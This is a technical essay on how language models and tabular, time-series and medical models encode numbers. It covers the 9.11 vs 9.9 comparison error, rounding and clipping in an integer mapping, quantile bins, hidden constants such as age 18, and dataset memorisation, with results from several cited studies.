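Under the whole-number reading, the model would have made five errors, but it made two. If Sandoval presented the numbers in each pair in the order shown here, a habit of choosing the second number doesn't explain the results either, because the model chose the first number when given 8.7 and 3.4.

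Sandoval could also switch the error on and off by copying the output of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. When he copied the attention output of layer 10 from the plain format into the failing one, the model answered 9.8, and copying in the other direction produced the error. This shows that the model can compare the two numbers correctly and that the prompt affects whether it does. But the same repair failed for 10.9 and 10.11, so he may have found the cause of one wrong answer and not of decimal errors in general.

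### Versions, verses and dates

In some contexts, 9.11 comes after 9.9. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, points to software versions, book sections and Bible verses, where the separator divides two whole numbers. Dates can work this way too, when 9.11 means 11 September. A model that has read many such numerals might apply the same order to decimals.

This account is hard to tell apart from the usual one because version order predicts the same five errors in Sandoval's table, three of which did not occur. Reading the numerals as dates predicts errors for 8.12 and 3.25, which did not occur either. Both of the model's errors involve .11, so the explanation may lie in associations with particular numerals, such as that of 11 with the attacks of 11 September 2001, though two errors are far too few to establish that.

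A better test would keep the numbers fixed and change what they refer to. If a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9 without context but answers correctly when the numbers are lengths in metres, it was probably mistaking what kind of numbers they were. If it still fails with metres, it probably has trouble with decimals. The test would also need many pairs, each presented in both orders, and models with different tokenisers.

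Liang ran a small version of this test in July 2025. Every model he tried answered the plain question correctly. When he asked which *version* was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose 9.9 and explained its answer by treating the numbers as decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but also confused versions with decimals in its explanation. By then, these models seemed to lean towards reading the numbers as decimals, even when asked about versions.

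The blog post *Which one is larger?* (2025) tested models with 3.11 and 3.9 in case they had memorised the famous example. GPT-5 failed without reasoning. With reasoning, it answered that 3.9 is the larger decimal and 3.11 is the later version of Python. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was right at its high reasoning setting and wrong at its medium and low ones. Each result comes from a single trial, and 3.11 and 3.9 are unusually likely to be read as versions, but the results suggest that reasoning helps a model consider both readings.

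Models don't usually make this error when comparing numbers. Yuchi and colleagues report 100% accuracy when both numbers use the same notation, and their models included the Llama model that Sandoval tested, though their pairs were probably easier to compare than 9.8 and 9.11. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier models sort decimals almost perfectly. All of these decimal tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger at mathematics, so the mistake now probably occurs mostly in small models that answer without reasoning.

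Language models still have trouble with version numbers. *SemVerBench* (2026) asked six models 240 questions in June 2026 about whether a given software version satisfies a given constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly better than the other five, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The constraints involve more than order, so the results don't show how often the models confuse versions with decimals.

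Recoding can introduce the same confusion before a model is involved. If a program reads a column of software versions as decimals and computes z-scores, version 9.11 gets a lower code than 9.9, and 9.1 and 9.10 get the same code. The integer mapping then preserves this wrong order. To avoid this, the program has to split each version at the point and treat the parts as separate whole numbers.

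## What rounding, clipping and ranking do to magnitudes

An encoding can keep values in order but lose the distances between them. Suppose a column of yearly incomes has a mean of 60,000 and a standard deviation of 80,000. The integer mapping from MachineLearningLM turns some of these incomes into the following codes.

| Income | z-score | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | -0.75 | 410 |
| 20,000 | -0.5 | 440 |
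| 20,300 | -0.496 | 440 |
| 30,000 | -0.375 | 455 |
| 120,000 | 0.75 | 590 |
| 400,000 | 4.25 | 999 |
| 4,000,000 | 49.25 | 999 |

Rounding gives 20,000 and 20,300 the same code, and clipping does the same to 400,000 and 4,000,000. The mapping also doesn't send zero to zero, so it doesn't preserve ratios. For example, 120,000 is four times 30,000, but its code is only 1.3 times as large.

### Rounding

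One step of the mapping is 1/120 of a standard deviation, or about 667 in this column. Converting a code back to the middle of its interval gives an income that is wrong by at most half a step, or about 333. The difference between two incomes can be wrong by up to a full step, because each code has its own rounding error.

Whether two values get the same code depends on where the interval edges fall. Code 440 covers incomes from about 19,667 to 20,333, so 19,700 and 20,300 share a code, but 20,300 and 20,400 don't, even though they are much closer together.

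An error of 333 is about 0.3% of an income of 120,000 but 17% of an income of 2,000. Rounding therefore causes the largest relative errors in the small values of a skewed column like this one.

For many columns, the rounding error is smaller than the measurement error. In the earlier example of body temperatures with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, a step is about 0.004 degrees. A thermometer that displays tenths of a degree can't measure such a small difference, so rounding loses nothing.

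### Clipping

Rounding changes a value by at most half a step, but clipping can change it by any amount. The mapping gives every z-score from about 4.15 upwards the code 999, so all incomes above about 392,300 share that code. Z-scores below about -4.16 get the code 0, but in this column only negative incomes could be that low, since incomes of zero or more get codes of 410 or higher.

If a share p of a column's values lies at least 4.15 standard deviations from the mean, those values alone contribute at least 4.15² × p, or about 17p, to the variance. The variance is 1 when values are measured in standard deviations, so clipping can affect at most about 5.8% of the rows used to compute the mean and standard deviation. New rows could fall outside the range more often.

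Extreme values also affect the rest of the column, because they increase the standard deviation, which is calculated before clipping. Suppose the incomes above belong to 1,000 people, and we add one person who earns a billion. The standard deviation rises to about 31.6 million and the step to about 263,000. Every income from 0 to about 137,000 now gets the code 496. Clipping limits the billionaire's code to 999, but rounding still removes most of the differences between the other 1,000 incomes.

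Taking logarithms before computing z-scores would reduce this problem, though it fails for people with no income. We could also compute the mean and standard deviation without the most extreme values.

### The shifted zero

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the comparisons that make sense on them. Three of his scales are useful here.

| Scale | What we can compare | Recodings that preserve it | Example |
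| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing function | Places in a race |
| Interval | Order and differences | ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | ax, with a > 0 | Income |

Celsius is only an interval scale, because its zero is arbitrary. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

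Before rounding and clipping, the integer mapping has the form ax + b. For the incomes, a is 0.0015 and b is 410, which is the code for an income of zero. The mapping therefore turns a ratio scale into an interval scale. Differences can still be recovered, up to rounding. For example, codes 455 and 590 are 135 apart, and multiplying 135 by the step gives the original difference of 90,000.

We can recover the ratios if we know the code for zero, which is 410 here. Subtracting 410 from 590 and 455 leaves 180 and 45, and 180 is four times 45. But MachineLearningLM's prompts don't include the column's mean and standard deviation, so the model would have to find the 410 some other way. It might guess 410 if many people in the table had no income.

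A classifier often doesn't need the ratios. Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose debt is more than three times their income, and debts have a mean of 90,000 and a standard deviation of 120,000. If i is the code for income and j is the code for debt, the lender's rule becomes j > 2i - 410. The boundary is still a straight line, so a model could learn it from labelled examples, but the rule is no longer a simple ratio test.

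### Ranks and quantile bins

Ranks keep only the order of the numbers, and so do quantile bins, which are a coarser form of ranking. Here are three encodings of the numbers 1 through 9 and 1,000.

| Encoding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten quantile bins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
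| Integer mapping | 458 | 459 | 459 | 460 | 460 | 460 | 461 | 461 | 462 | 860 |

The quantile bins keep all ten numbers distinct, but they make the gap of 991 between 9 and 1,000 the same size as the gap between 8 and 9. The integer mapping merges some of the small numbers but preserves the large gap. It puts 398 codes between 9 and 1,000, which corresponds to a difference of about 990.

If we replace 1,000 with a million, the quantile codes stay the same. The integer mapping then gives all nine small numbers the code 460, while the million still gets 860. Quantile bins work better for this column if the largest number is a typing error or if the task depends on differences among the small ones.

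The distorted distances matter when a model classifies a row by looking for similar rows. The number 9 is much closer to 1 than to 1,000, but its quantile code is eight steps from the code for 1 and only one step from the code for 1,000. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, would therefore match 9 with 1,000 if it compared quantile codes and had only those two examples to choose from.

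### A rounding test with Claude

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested whether the precision of numbers explains why language models classify tables poorly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled rows from a table and asked it to classify other rows from the same table. The model received everything in one message, as comma-separated text, and couldn't run code. The columns were numbered instead of named, and their values kept their original units.

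Eight standard classifiers, including a random forest and nearest neighbours, learned from the same rows. Garnelo and Czarnecki scaled accuracy so that 0 matches always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best standard classifier on the original data. They then tested five possible causes of Claude's poor results.

| Possible cause | What they changed | Result for Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
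| Overlapping classes | Moved the classes apart in five steps | Improved little, reaching a score of about 0.4 |
| Table written as text | Added the correct answers as an extra column | Found and copied them almost perfectly, even in wide tables |
| Precision of the numbers | Rounded to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No effect (r = -0.02) |
| Too many rows to classify at once | Asked for all, half or a quarter of them | Scores of 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |
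| Too many columns | Mixed the columns into a smaller or larger number of new ones | Scores fell as columns were added (r = -0.21) |

Here r is the correlation between the score and the quantity that was varied, such as the number of decimal places. It ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

In the last test, each new column was a randomly weighted sum of the original columns. Adding more of these columns preserves more of the original information, and the standard classifiers did as well or better with more of them. Claude did worse, and with 16 or more columns it usually did no better than always guessing the most common class.

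They repeated the test with 20 artificial two-column tables, which they expanded to as many as 64 columns. The extra columns contained no new information, so the standard classifiers again stayed level or improved, while Claude's score fell rapidly. This makes the number of columns a more convincing cause than any of the other four. But extra columns also make the prompt longer, and the copying test shows only that Claude can look up an answer in a long prompt, not that it can combine many numbers in one.

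The rounding result is good evidence that long decimals did not hold Claude back on these tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki describe the hypothesis in terms of tokenisation, but the result is weaker evidence about that because they didn't vary the tokeniser.

Rounding also changed little in some of the tables. In one, every value is a whole number from 1 to 5. In others, rounding was severe but did no harm. One table contains sonar readings between 0 and 1, so rounding to one decimal place leaves at most 11 different values per column. The standard deviation of such readings can't exceed 0.5, so each step of 0.1 is at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is at least 24 times the integer mapping's step.

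The standard classifiers didn't perform worse with rounding either, which suggests that the classes in these tables don't depend on small differences. The result could be different for tables where they do.

The number of columns may also have hidden an effect of precision. Six of the 11 tables have more than 16 columns, and if Claude was already close to guessing on those, changing the precision of the numbers could hardly affect its performance. Repeating the rounding test on tables with two to four columns would show whether precision matters when the model can do the task.

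Garnelo and Czarnecki also didn't test recoding. The integer mapping puts all columns on a common scale, which could help or hurt for reasons unrelated to the number of decimals. On their two-column tables, Claude's predictions agreed with a nearest-neighbour classifier's on 91.0% of test points. The highest agreement, 91.6%, was with another distance-based method. This suggests that the model may compare rows by distance. If so, a column measured in thousands will outweigh one measured in tenths unless someone rescales them.

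In wider tables, none of the 252 standard models tested agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions, so we can't assume that Claude still relied on distances. Claude's own explanations don't settle the question, because the rule it described didn't match the pattern in the data for 14 of the 20 artificial tables.

Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops a model for tables and so benefits if general models do badly at this task. The tests also cover only one model, without tools. A model that can run code could train a random forest instead of classifying the rows itself.

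### Recognising a dataset by its numbers

The main tests use 11 of the original 19 tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki removed four because no standard classifier could beat guessing on them, and another four because Claude seemed to have memorised them.

One test for memorisation removed every row of one class from the labelled examples and then asked the model to classify those rows. A standard classifier always gets them wrong because it never predicts a label missing from its examples. Claude gave the original labels almost perfectly for two well-known datasets, on breast cancer and iris flowers, and often gave them for two others, on wines and banknotes.

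The columns had no names, so if Claude recognised these datasets, it must have done so from the values. Exact decimals can identify a dataset. Rounding or recoding them might therefore lower a model's accuracy on a famous dataset by making it harder to recognise, even if the model classifies new data just as well with rounded or recoded values.

But a model could also pass this test without having memorised anything. The prompt told Claude that the labels were whole numbers starting from 0. If the labelled flowers belong to classes 0 and 2, and all the others look different from both, 1 is a sensible guess. The four datasets that Claude did well on have fairly distinct classes, which would make this easier. So Garnelo and Czarnecki may have excluded some tables on which Claude was learning from the prompt.

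### Currency forecasts and precision

A task that needs precise numbers would be a better test of how much rounding hurts performance. Dong and colleagues suggest that currency forecasting is such a task. They attribute MachineLearningLM's poor results on it partly to a lack of numeric precision and partly to training that treated rows as independent, when forecasts depend on trends over time.

OpenML's *FOREX_audsgd-day-High* (2019) describes a closely related dataset. Each row covers one day of trading between two currencies and contains the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices for both buying and selling. The task is to predict whether the highest price will rise the next day. The two answers are almost equally common, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

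Dong and colleagues report these percentage accuracies with 512 examples.

| Method | Australian dollar and Swiss franc | Australian dollar and Japanese yen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabICL | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| Random forest | 52.6 | 61.3 |
| MachineLearningLM | 49.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5 | 49.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.4 | 57.8 |

Rounding could distort or erase small price differences here. Suppose the prices in each column have a standard deviation of 0.04, so that one step of the integer mapping is about 0.0003. If the day's highest price is 0.002 above the closing price, the two are only about 6 codes apart, and rounding can change that difference by up to one code. A gap of 0.0002 between the buying and selling prices is smaller than a step, so it mostly disappears.

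The random forest's results don't fit this explanation well, since it did about as badly as MachineLearningLM. If it received the original prices, precise numbers were not enough to do well. If it received the integers, both models lacked the same precision, so we can't tell from the comparison whether precision matters.

Dong and colleagues don't state which inputs the forest received. In their published evaluation code, only the deep-learning models go through the prompt-writing step, which suggests that the forest didn't need recoded values. But their description of the code doesn't rule out recoding during data preparation, an earlier step that the forest shares with those models.

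The comparison with the forest is also uncertain. The accuracies are consistent with a test set of 367 days, so chance could easily move each one by 5 points. With 1,024 examples, the forest scored 62.4% and 61.9%, while MachineLearningLM scored 51.5% and 54.2%. More precise inputs could explain the forest's clear lead at that size, but the forest could also be the better learner.

On other tables, MachineLearningLM can fall far behind TabICL without any loss of precision. With 512 examples, its largest gap is 23.3 points on LED24, where every column contains only zeros and ones. It trails by 19.1 points on a table of simulated genetic data, whose columns have three possible values. The integer mapping keeps such values distinct, so rounding can't be the cause. The 21.5-point gap on the Swiss franc table may have a similar cause, such as difficulty combining several columns.

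TabICL might also have benefited from how the data were split. If Dong and colleagues split the days at random, the 512 examples would include the day after a test day about 28% of the time. That day's row contains its highest price, which reveals the answer. A model could find the row by matching one day's closing price with the next day's opening price. Precise prices would make this matching easier, so they would help the model find the answer without improving its forecast.

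Dong and colleagues also tested five currency tables with hourly prices, where the next hour would rarely be among the examples. With 512 examples, nearest neighbours, the random forest, Qwen and MachineLearningLM all scored between 49% and 54%. We can't tell from these tables how much rounding reduces accuracy, because no method had much accuracy to lose and Dong and colleagues list no TabICL results for them.

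Running TabICL on the same days twice, once with the original prices and once with the integers, would answer most of these questions. If its accuracy stayed near 71% with the integers, they would contain enough information, and the problem would lie in how MachineLearningLM uses them.

### Time series in Chronos

The original Chronos forecasting models, which Amazon released in 2024, also turn numbers into tokens. They divide each series by the average absolute size of its past values, then assign each result to one of 4,094 equal-width bins between -15 and 15. Each bin has its own token.

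Unlike the integer mapping, this scaling keeps zero at 0. It also preserves ratios up to rounding, so a day with twice the usual sales gets a scaled value twice as large.

The drawback is that the step size depends on the level of a series, not on how much it varies. If a shop sells about 10,000 items a day, the bins are about 73 items wide, so when its sales vary by only about 100 items, most days fall into a handful of bins. If the standard deviation of the same series is 100, z-scores with the integer mapping would give steps of about 1 item.

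Chronos clips rare large values to 15 times the series' average. If a shop sells 100 units of a product on one day and none on the other 99, the average is 1 unit a day, so Chronos clips the 100 to 15. For the same reason, the original Chronos models can't forecast a value more than 15 times the past average, which matters for a series that grows quickly.

Chronos uses equal-width bins rather than quantile bins because a new series may have a very different distribution from the training data. Quantile bins fitted to one collection of series could be much too coarse for another.

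Later versions of Chronos dropped the bins. Chronos-Bolt, from November 2024, takes groups of consecutive values as numeric input and predicts several future values at once. Chronos-2, from October 2025, computes z-scores and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that is nearly linear around zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. This shrinks extreme values without merging them.

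Amazon reports that Chronos-Bolt is more accurate and much faster than the original models. But the new version changed both how the model reads past values and how it produces forecasts, so we can't attribute the higher accuracy to dropping binning.

### Gene activity as ranks and bins

Some models of living cells discard magnitudes on purpose. Their input is the number of RNA molecules detected for each gene in a cell. These counts depend partly on the equipment and on how thoroughly the laboratory measured each cell, so a count of 20 in one experiment may mean the same as a count of 10 in another.

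Geneformer, released in 2023, represents a cell as a list of gene names in order of activity. It first divides each gene's activity by that gene's typical level across millions of cells, so that genes that are active everywhere don't always come first. If one gene is at 6 times its typical level and another is at 2 times, the first gene comes earlier in the list. If the first gene is already at the top, raising it from 6 to 60 times its typical level doesn't change the list.

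scGPT, published in 2024, gives each gene a token for its name and a separate code for its activity. It assigns the activity codes by dividing each cell's nonzero counts into quantile bins, and zero has its own code. The highest bin therefore always contains the most active genes in that cell, whatever their original counts were.

Both encodings stay the same if every count in a cell doubles. This is useful when the doubling comes from more thorough measurement, but it also hides a real doubling of the cell's total RNA. Both encodings also hide whether the cell's most active gene is slightly or vastly more active than the next one.

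Another cell model from 2024, scFoundation, takes gene activity as continuous numbers rather than ranks or bins. It, Geneformer and scGPT also differ in their training data, size and training tasks, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show how much ranking or binning reduces it.

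## How recoding hides numbers that carry meaning

Some numbers have a meaning of their own. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius, a bank balance of zero means an empty account, and people in many countries become adults at 18. Recoding can damage the meaning of such constants in two ways.

- **Merging**: the constant gets the same code as its neighbours, so the code no longer shows which side of it a value lies on.
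- **Loss of recognisability**: the constant keeps a code of its own, but the code doesn't look like the constant.

In the income example from the previous section, the integer mapping would erase a benefit limit of 20,000, because it gives incomes just above and just below the limit the same code, 440. If recoding only makes a constant unrecognisable, the constant is still in the data, and converting its code back recovers it.

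Some constants can share a code with other numbers without losing their meaning. For a threshold such as 18, a bin edge at 18 is enough, so 18 and 19 can share a code as long as 17 has a different one. A special value such as zero needs its own code.

### What happens to age 18

Here are the codes that the integer mapping from MachineLearningLM gives to some ages in two samples of people.

| Age | Mean 38, standard deviation 13 | Mean 45, standard deviation 18 |
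| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 306 | 313 |
| 18 | 315 | 320 |
| 19 | 325 | 327 |
| 65 | 749 | 633 |

Each year of age has its own code, so 17 and 18 remain distinct in both samples. But nothing about 315 indicates adulthood, and the code changes between samples, so a model can't learn a fixed meaning for it. In the first sample, the integer 18 would stand for an age of about minus 14, so anything a model has learned about the numeral 18 is useless here.

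Wider bins would also merge the constant. Ten equal-width bins from 0 to 100 put everyone aged 10 to 19 together.

### Zero, percentages, cut-offs and missing data

If a column of temperatures has a mean of 12 degrees Celsius and a standard deviation of 8, the freezing point is recoded as 320, the same code as age 18 in the second sample.

In percentages, 0, 50 and 100 have special meaning. Suppose a column of vote shares has a mean of 44% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Every share from 49.95% up to 50.05% is then coded as 560, so in a very close election the winner and the loser can get the same code. The codes also don't show that no share can exceed 100%.

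Quantile bins are set without regard to the fixed cut-offs that doctors use to define many conditions. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) sorts laboratory results into ten quantile bins, or deciles. Some of the outcomes to predict are defined by fixed limits, such as haemoglobin below 7.0 grams per decilitre or sodium of at least 160 milliequivalents per litre. Sodium levels that high are rare, so the top decile mixes them with much milder results.

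Codes for missing data can cause both kinds of damage at once. Suppose a tenth of the ages in the first sample are missing and the database records them as -999. The column's mean falls to about -66 and its standard deviation rises to about 311. Recoding then turns each missing age into 140, which looks like any other recoded value, and turns both 17 and 18 into 532.

### When hiding a constant should matter

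The argument that this harms prediction has three premises.

1. The model has learned what the constant means, for instance that people can vote from the age of 18.
2. The prompt shows what the column measures and in which unit, so the model can connect an 18 with an age in years.
3. The task depends on the constant, as when the model has to predict who voted in an election.

Even if all three are true, labelled examples can make up for the loss. Given a prompt with hundreds of voters and non-voters, a model may find a boundary between 306 and 315 without identifying the numbers as ages. We should therefore expect recoding to do the most harm when there are few examples.

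MachineLearningLM's prompts don't meet the second premise, because Dong and colleagues left out the column names to compare the model fairly with standard classifiers and to reduce the risk of memorisation. The synthetic tables it was trained on also contained no real-world constants to learn. With 32 examples, it beat, on average, TabuLa-8B, a language model for tables that uses column names. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this to show how much column names help.

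### Experiments that hide names and values

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, gave 20 labelled rows from a dataset to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked the models to classify further rows. In one version, the columns had descriptive names and the numbers kept their natural scale. In another, the columns were called X1, X2 and so on, category codes replaced text, and all numbers were standardised. The table gives accuracy on four datasets that the models showed no sign of having memorised.

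| Dataset | GPT-3.5, natural | GPT-3.5, standardised | GPT-4, natural | GPT-4, standardised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACS Income | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| ICU | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| FICO | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| ACS Travel | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

A fifth dataset, Spaceship Titanic, did not show this drop. It describes a fictional event with invented column names, so the models had no outside knowledge to lose, which fits the first premise. But the experiment removed names and natural scales together, so we can't tell how much of the drop in the other datasets came from changing the numbers.

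In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to predict a number from a row of measurements in 20 scientific datasets. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

With five examples and no column names, the models' median R² was about 0. Correct names raised it to about 0.35. Ma and colleagues then kept the names but multiplied each column, including the one to predict, by its own undisclosed factor, making values 5 to 32 times larger or smaller. They also attached names to the wrong columns and used names from an unrelated subject.

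| Prompt with five examples | Gain in R² over the same values without names |
| --- | --- |
| Correct names, original values | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Names attached to the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated subject | -0.063 |

Rescaling removed about a third of the benefit of the column names. Multiplying a column by a constant preserves order, ratios and zero, so this loss must come from making the values harder to recognise. The integer mapping also shifts zero, which could make them even harder to recognise. The rest of the benefit remained because a name can indicate whether a column matters and in which direction, whatever the scale.

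This is the best evidence available on hidden magnitudes, but it doesn't test individual constants. Many of the datasets come from engineering and chemistry, where a task may depend on a plausible range more than on one threshold such as 18. Rescaling the target column may also explain part of the loss.

The benefit of names shrank to 0.04 with 100 examples. Ma and colleagues tested rescaling with only five examples, but if names add so little at 100, making the values unrecognisable probably does little harm then too. MachineLearningLM's integers are meant for prompts with hundreds of examples, where this loss should matter least.

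Recoding a column's numbers but keeping its name could also mislead a model. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues used textbook formulas with two inputs, such as the width and depth of a beam. The two inputs were equal in every example, so only their names distinguished them. Swapping the names moved predictions towards the swapped formula in 92.1% of comparisons. A model that relies on names this much might apply its knowledge of ages to a column called "age" that contains codes.

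Results differ across other studies on how much names matter. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) used language models to help build decision trees from a few examples. Replacing the names of columns and classes with numbers lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 20.14 percentage points. In *ConTextTab* (2025), removing the meaning of column names lowered accuracy by only about 1% and R² by about 2%. The model in that study was trained specifically to learn from tables, so it may depend less on outside knowledge.

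Some older comparisons are hard to interpret. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that a well-known test of TabLLM, which turns table rows into sentences, removed the sentence template along with the names. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from either change.

### When no information is lost

Recoding can make a task much harder even if every value keeps its own code. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 12 language models to add pairs of integers between 0 and 2⁶⁴. With ordinary digits, accuracy ranged from 73.8% to 99.8%. When symbols reversibly replaced the digits in the same sums, for example Y for 7, no model got more than 7.5% right.

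Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, ran a similar test with real numerals, writing 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari, Thai and Tamil. Accuracy fell by an average of about 66% to 87% in the four large models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

Yet the same models could usually translate the numerals into ordinary digits, with average accuracy of 77% to 92% when that was the only task. The main difficulty was therefore using the numbers, or writing the answer, which had to be in the same script as the question. The models were also told to give only the answer, so they could not write out a translation first.

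Unfamiliar scripts often take more tokens per digit, which also lowered accuracy, but this can't explain the whole drop. When Reddy and colleagues controlled for it in a statistical analysis of three of the models and 15 of the scripts, the odds of a correct answer were still only about 28% as high with Perso-Arabic digits as with ordinary ones, and about 3% as high with Chinese numerals.

Models can make mistakes with familiar digits when the format is unfamiliar. Reddy and colleagues also wrote 922,436.38 in five other ways, including 922.436,38, which is common in Europe. When the models had to answer in the same format, their accuracy was lowest with the European one. In training text, groups of digits separated by full stops often belong to internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

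The integer mapping uses ordinary digits, and comparing two codes is no harder than comparing two other integers, so we shouldn't expect losses this large from it. But to use what it has learned about 18, a model must first work out that 315 means 18. These experiments show that models can fail at a task that includes such a step, even if they can do the step by itself.

### When hiding familiar values helps

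Recognisable values can also help a model in an unwanted way, by letting it recall answers from a dataset it has memorised. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reproduce the entire iris and wine datasets. Memorisation may also explain the near-perfect recall of missing iris labels that Garnelo and Czarnecki reported for Claude.

Bordt and colleagues measured the effect by changing a few digits that made no difference to the task and by rewording names and categories. This lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on memorised datasets and had no effect on new ones. In the most striking case, GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic passenger dataset fell from 96% to 82% when they changed digits and hid passengers' names and other identifiers. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this problem appears in datasets with meaningful column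 names or categories, where a model's general knowledge is also most useful.

Recoding a famous dataset can make a prediction test more reliable by keeping a model from using memorised answers, but it also keeps the model from using legitimate knowledge. Ma and colleagues found that correct names improved results for 93 of 100 combinations of model and dataset. Thirty of the 100 combinations used datasets released after the models' training, and at least 23 of those improved, so memorisation can't explain the benefit in general.

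Researchers can test for memorisation without recoding everything. Bordt and colleagues asked models to complete rows from the original file, and *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions about original and altered rows. A hospital using its own unpublished records has little reason to hide the values, since the model is unlikely to have seen them.

### Medical records and reference ranges

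We can study merging separately in models trained on hospital records. Researchers usually train these models from scratch on coded events, such as "potassium test" followed by "ninth decile". Models trained this way have never read that a potassium level of 7.0 is dangerous and can learn it only from what happens to patients.

In *Representation Before Training*, Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of binning in such models. They point out that potassium levels of 5.5 and 7.0 milliequivalents per litre are both too high but carry different risks to the heart, and that deciles are likely to put them in the same bin. As an alternative, they placed bin edges at the limits of each test's reference range, the range doctors consider normal. One version had 5 bins below the range, 10 inside it and 5 above it, and another had 10 in each part.

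The language models were given records from the first 24 hours of a hospital stay. Linear models then used the language models' internal state to predict outcomes over the next 24 hours. The table shows two of the eight outcome groups. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome is ranked above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order of patients matches the actual order, with 1 for a perfect match.

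| Bins per test | Where the edges are | Abnormal laboratory results (AUROC) | Electrolyte levels (rank correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Quantiles | 0.780 | 0.450 |
| 20 | Quantiles | 0.774 | 0.443 |
| 20 | Reference range (5-10-5) | 0.771 | 0.444 |
| 30 | Quantiles | 0.782 | 0.440 |
| 30 | Reference range (10-10-10) | 0.777 | 0.439 |
| 100 | Quantiles | 0.769 | 0.440 |

Neither reference ranges nor finer bins helped. None of the differences from deciles was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, in these groups or the other six.

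With 100 quantile bins, the models learned much of the reference ranges by themselves. A linear classifier predicted from a bin's embedding, with 93% to 97% accuracy, whether the bin was inside the normal range. With 10 or 20 quantile bins, it did no better than always giving the most common answer. So fine bins can preserve a constant well enough for a model to learn it, but this did not improve the models' predictions.

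The test may understate the value of a well-placed edge. The thresholds that defined the outcomes were more severe than the reference limits. For those outcomes, Lee and colleagues also excluded patients who had already crossed the threshold on the first day, so an edge at that threshold would not have separated any of the remaining patients' earlier results.

More precise values seem to help when a model has to predict a test result as a number. *LabTOP* (2025) found that accuracy improved steadily with more quantile bins and was best when the model wrote exact values digit by digit. Precision matters more in this task because a model that predicts bins can only estimate a value from the bins' averages.

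Connecting each value to its test mattered more than where the bin edges fell. Many models use one token for the test and another for the decile, and share the decile tokens among all tests. The "ninth decile" token then means something different after a potassium test than after a heart rate. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with using a single token for each combination of test and decile in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*. The single token gave better predictions on 73 of 74 tasks.

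Guo and colleagues attribute the gain to the model no longer having to learn which test each decile belongs to. Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in adult patients. With deciles, the advantage was a 0.069 increase in the rank correlation for electrolyte levels, while none of the bin-edge changes in the table increased that correlation. Ma and colleagues' result is similar in one respect, because attaching names to the wrong columns did much more damage than hiding the scale.

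### Ways to keep the constants

The right remedy depends on whether the recoding has merged a constant or only made it unrecognisable.

| Remedy | Prevents merging | Keeps the constant recognisable | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bin edges at known thresholds | Yes, for the chosen thresholds | No | Someone must choose the thresholds |
| Original value next to the code | Yes | Yes | More tokens in every row |
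| Flags for special values | Yes, for the flagged values | Yes, if the flag has a clear name | An extra column for each flag |
| Mapping stated in the prompt | No | Yes, if the model can apply it | A few tokens per column, plus a calculation |

Bin edges at 18 and 65 would keep children, working-age adults and older people apart in every sample. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that these edges won't always improve predictions, so using them makes most sense when the task depends directly on the thresholds.

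**Writing both numbers**, as in 18/315, keeps the familiar value and the common scale. In Qwen's tokeniser, this takes seven tokens including the comma, instead of four for the code alone. For a table with 20 numerical columns of two-digit values, the number of rows that fit in 32,000 tokens would fall from 400 to about 230. If only the age column used both numbers, about 385 rows would fit.

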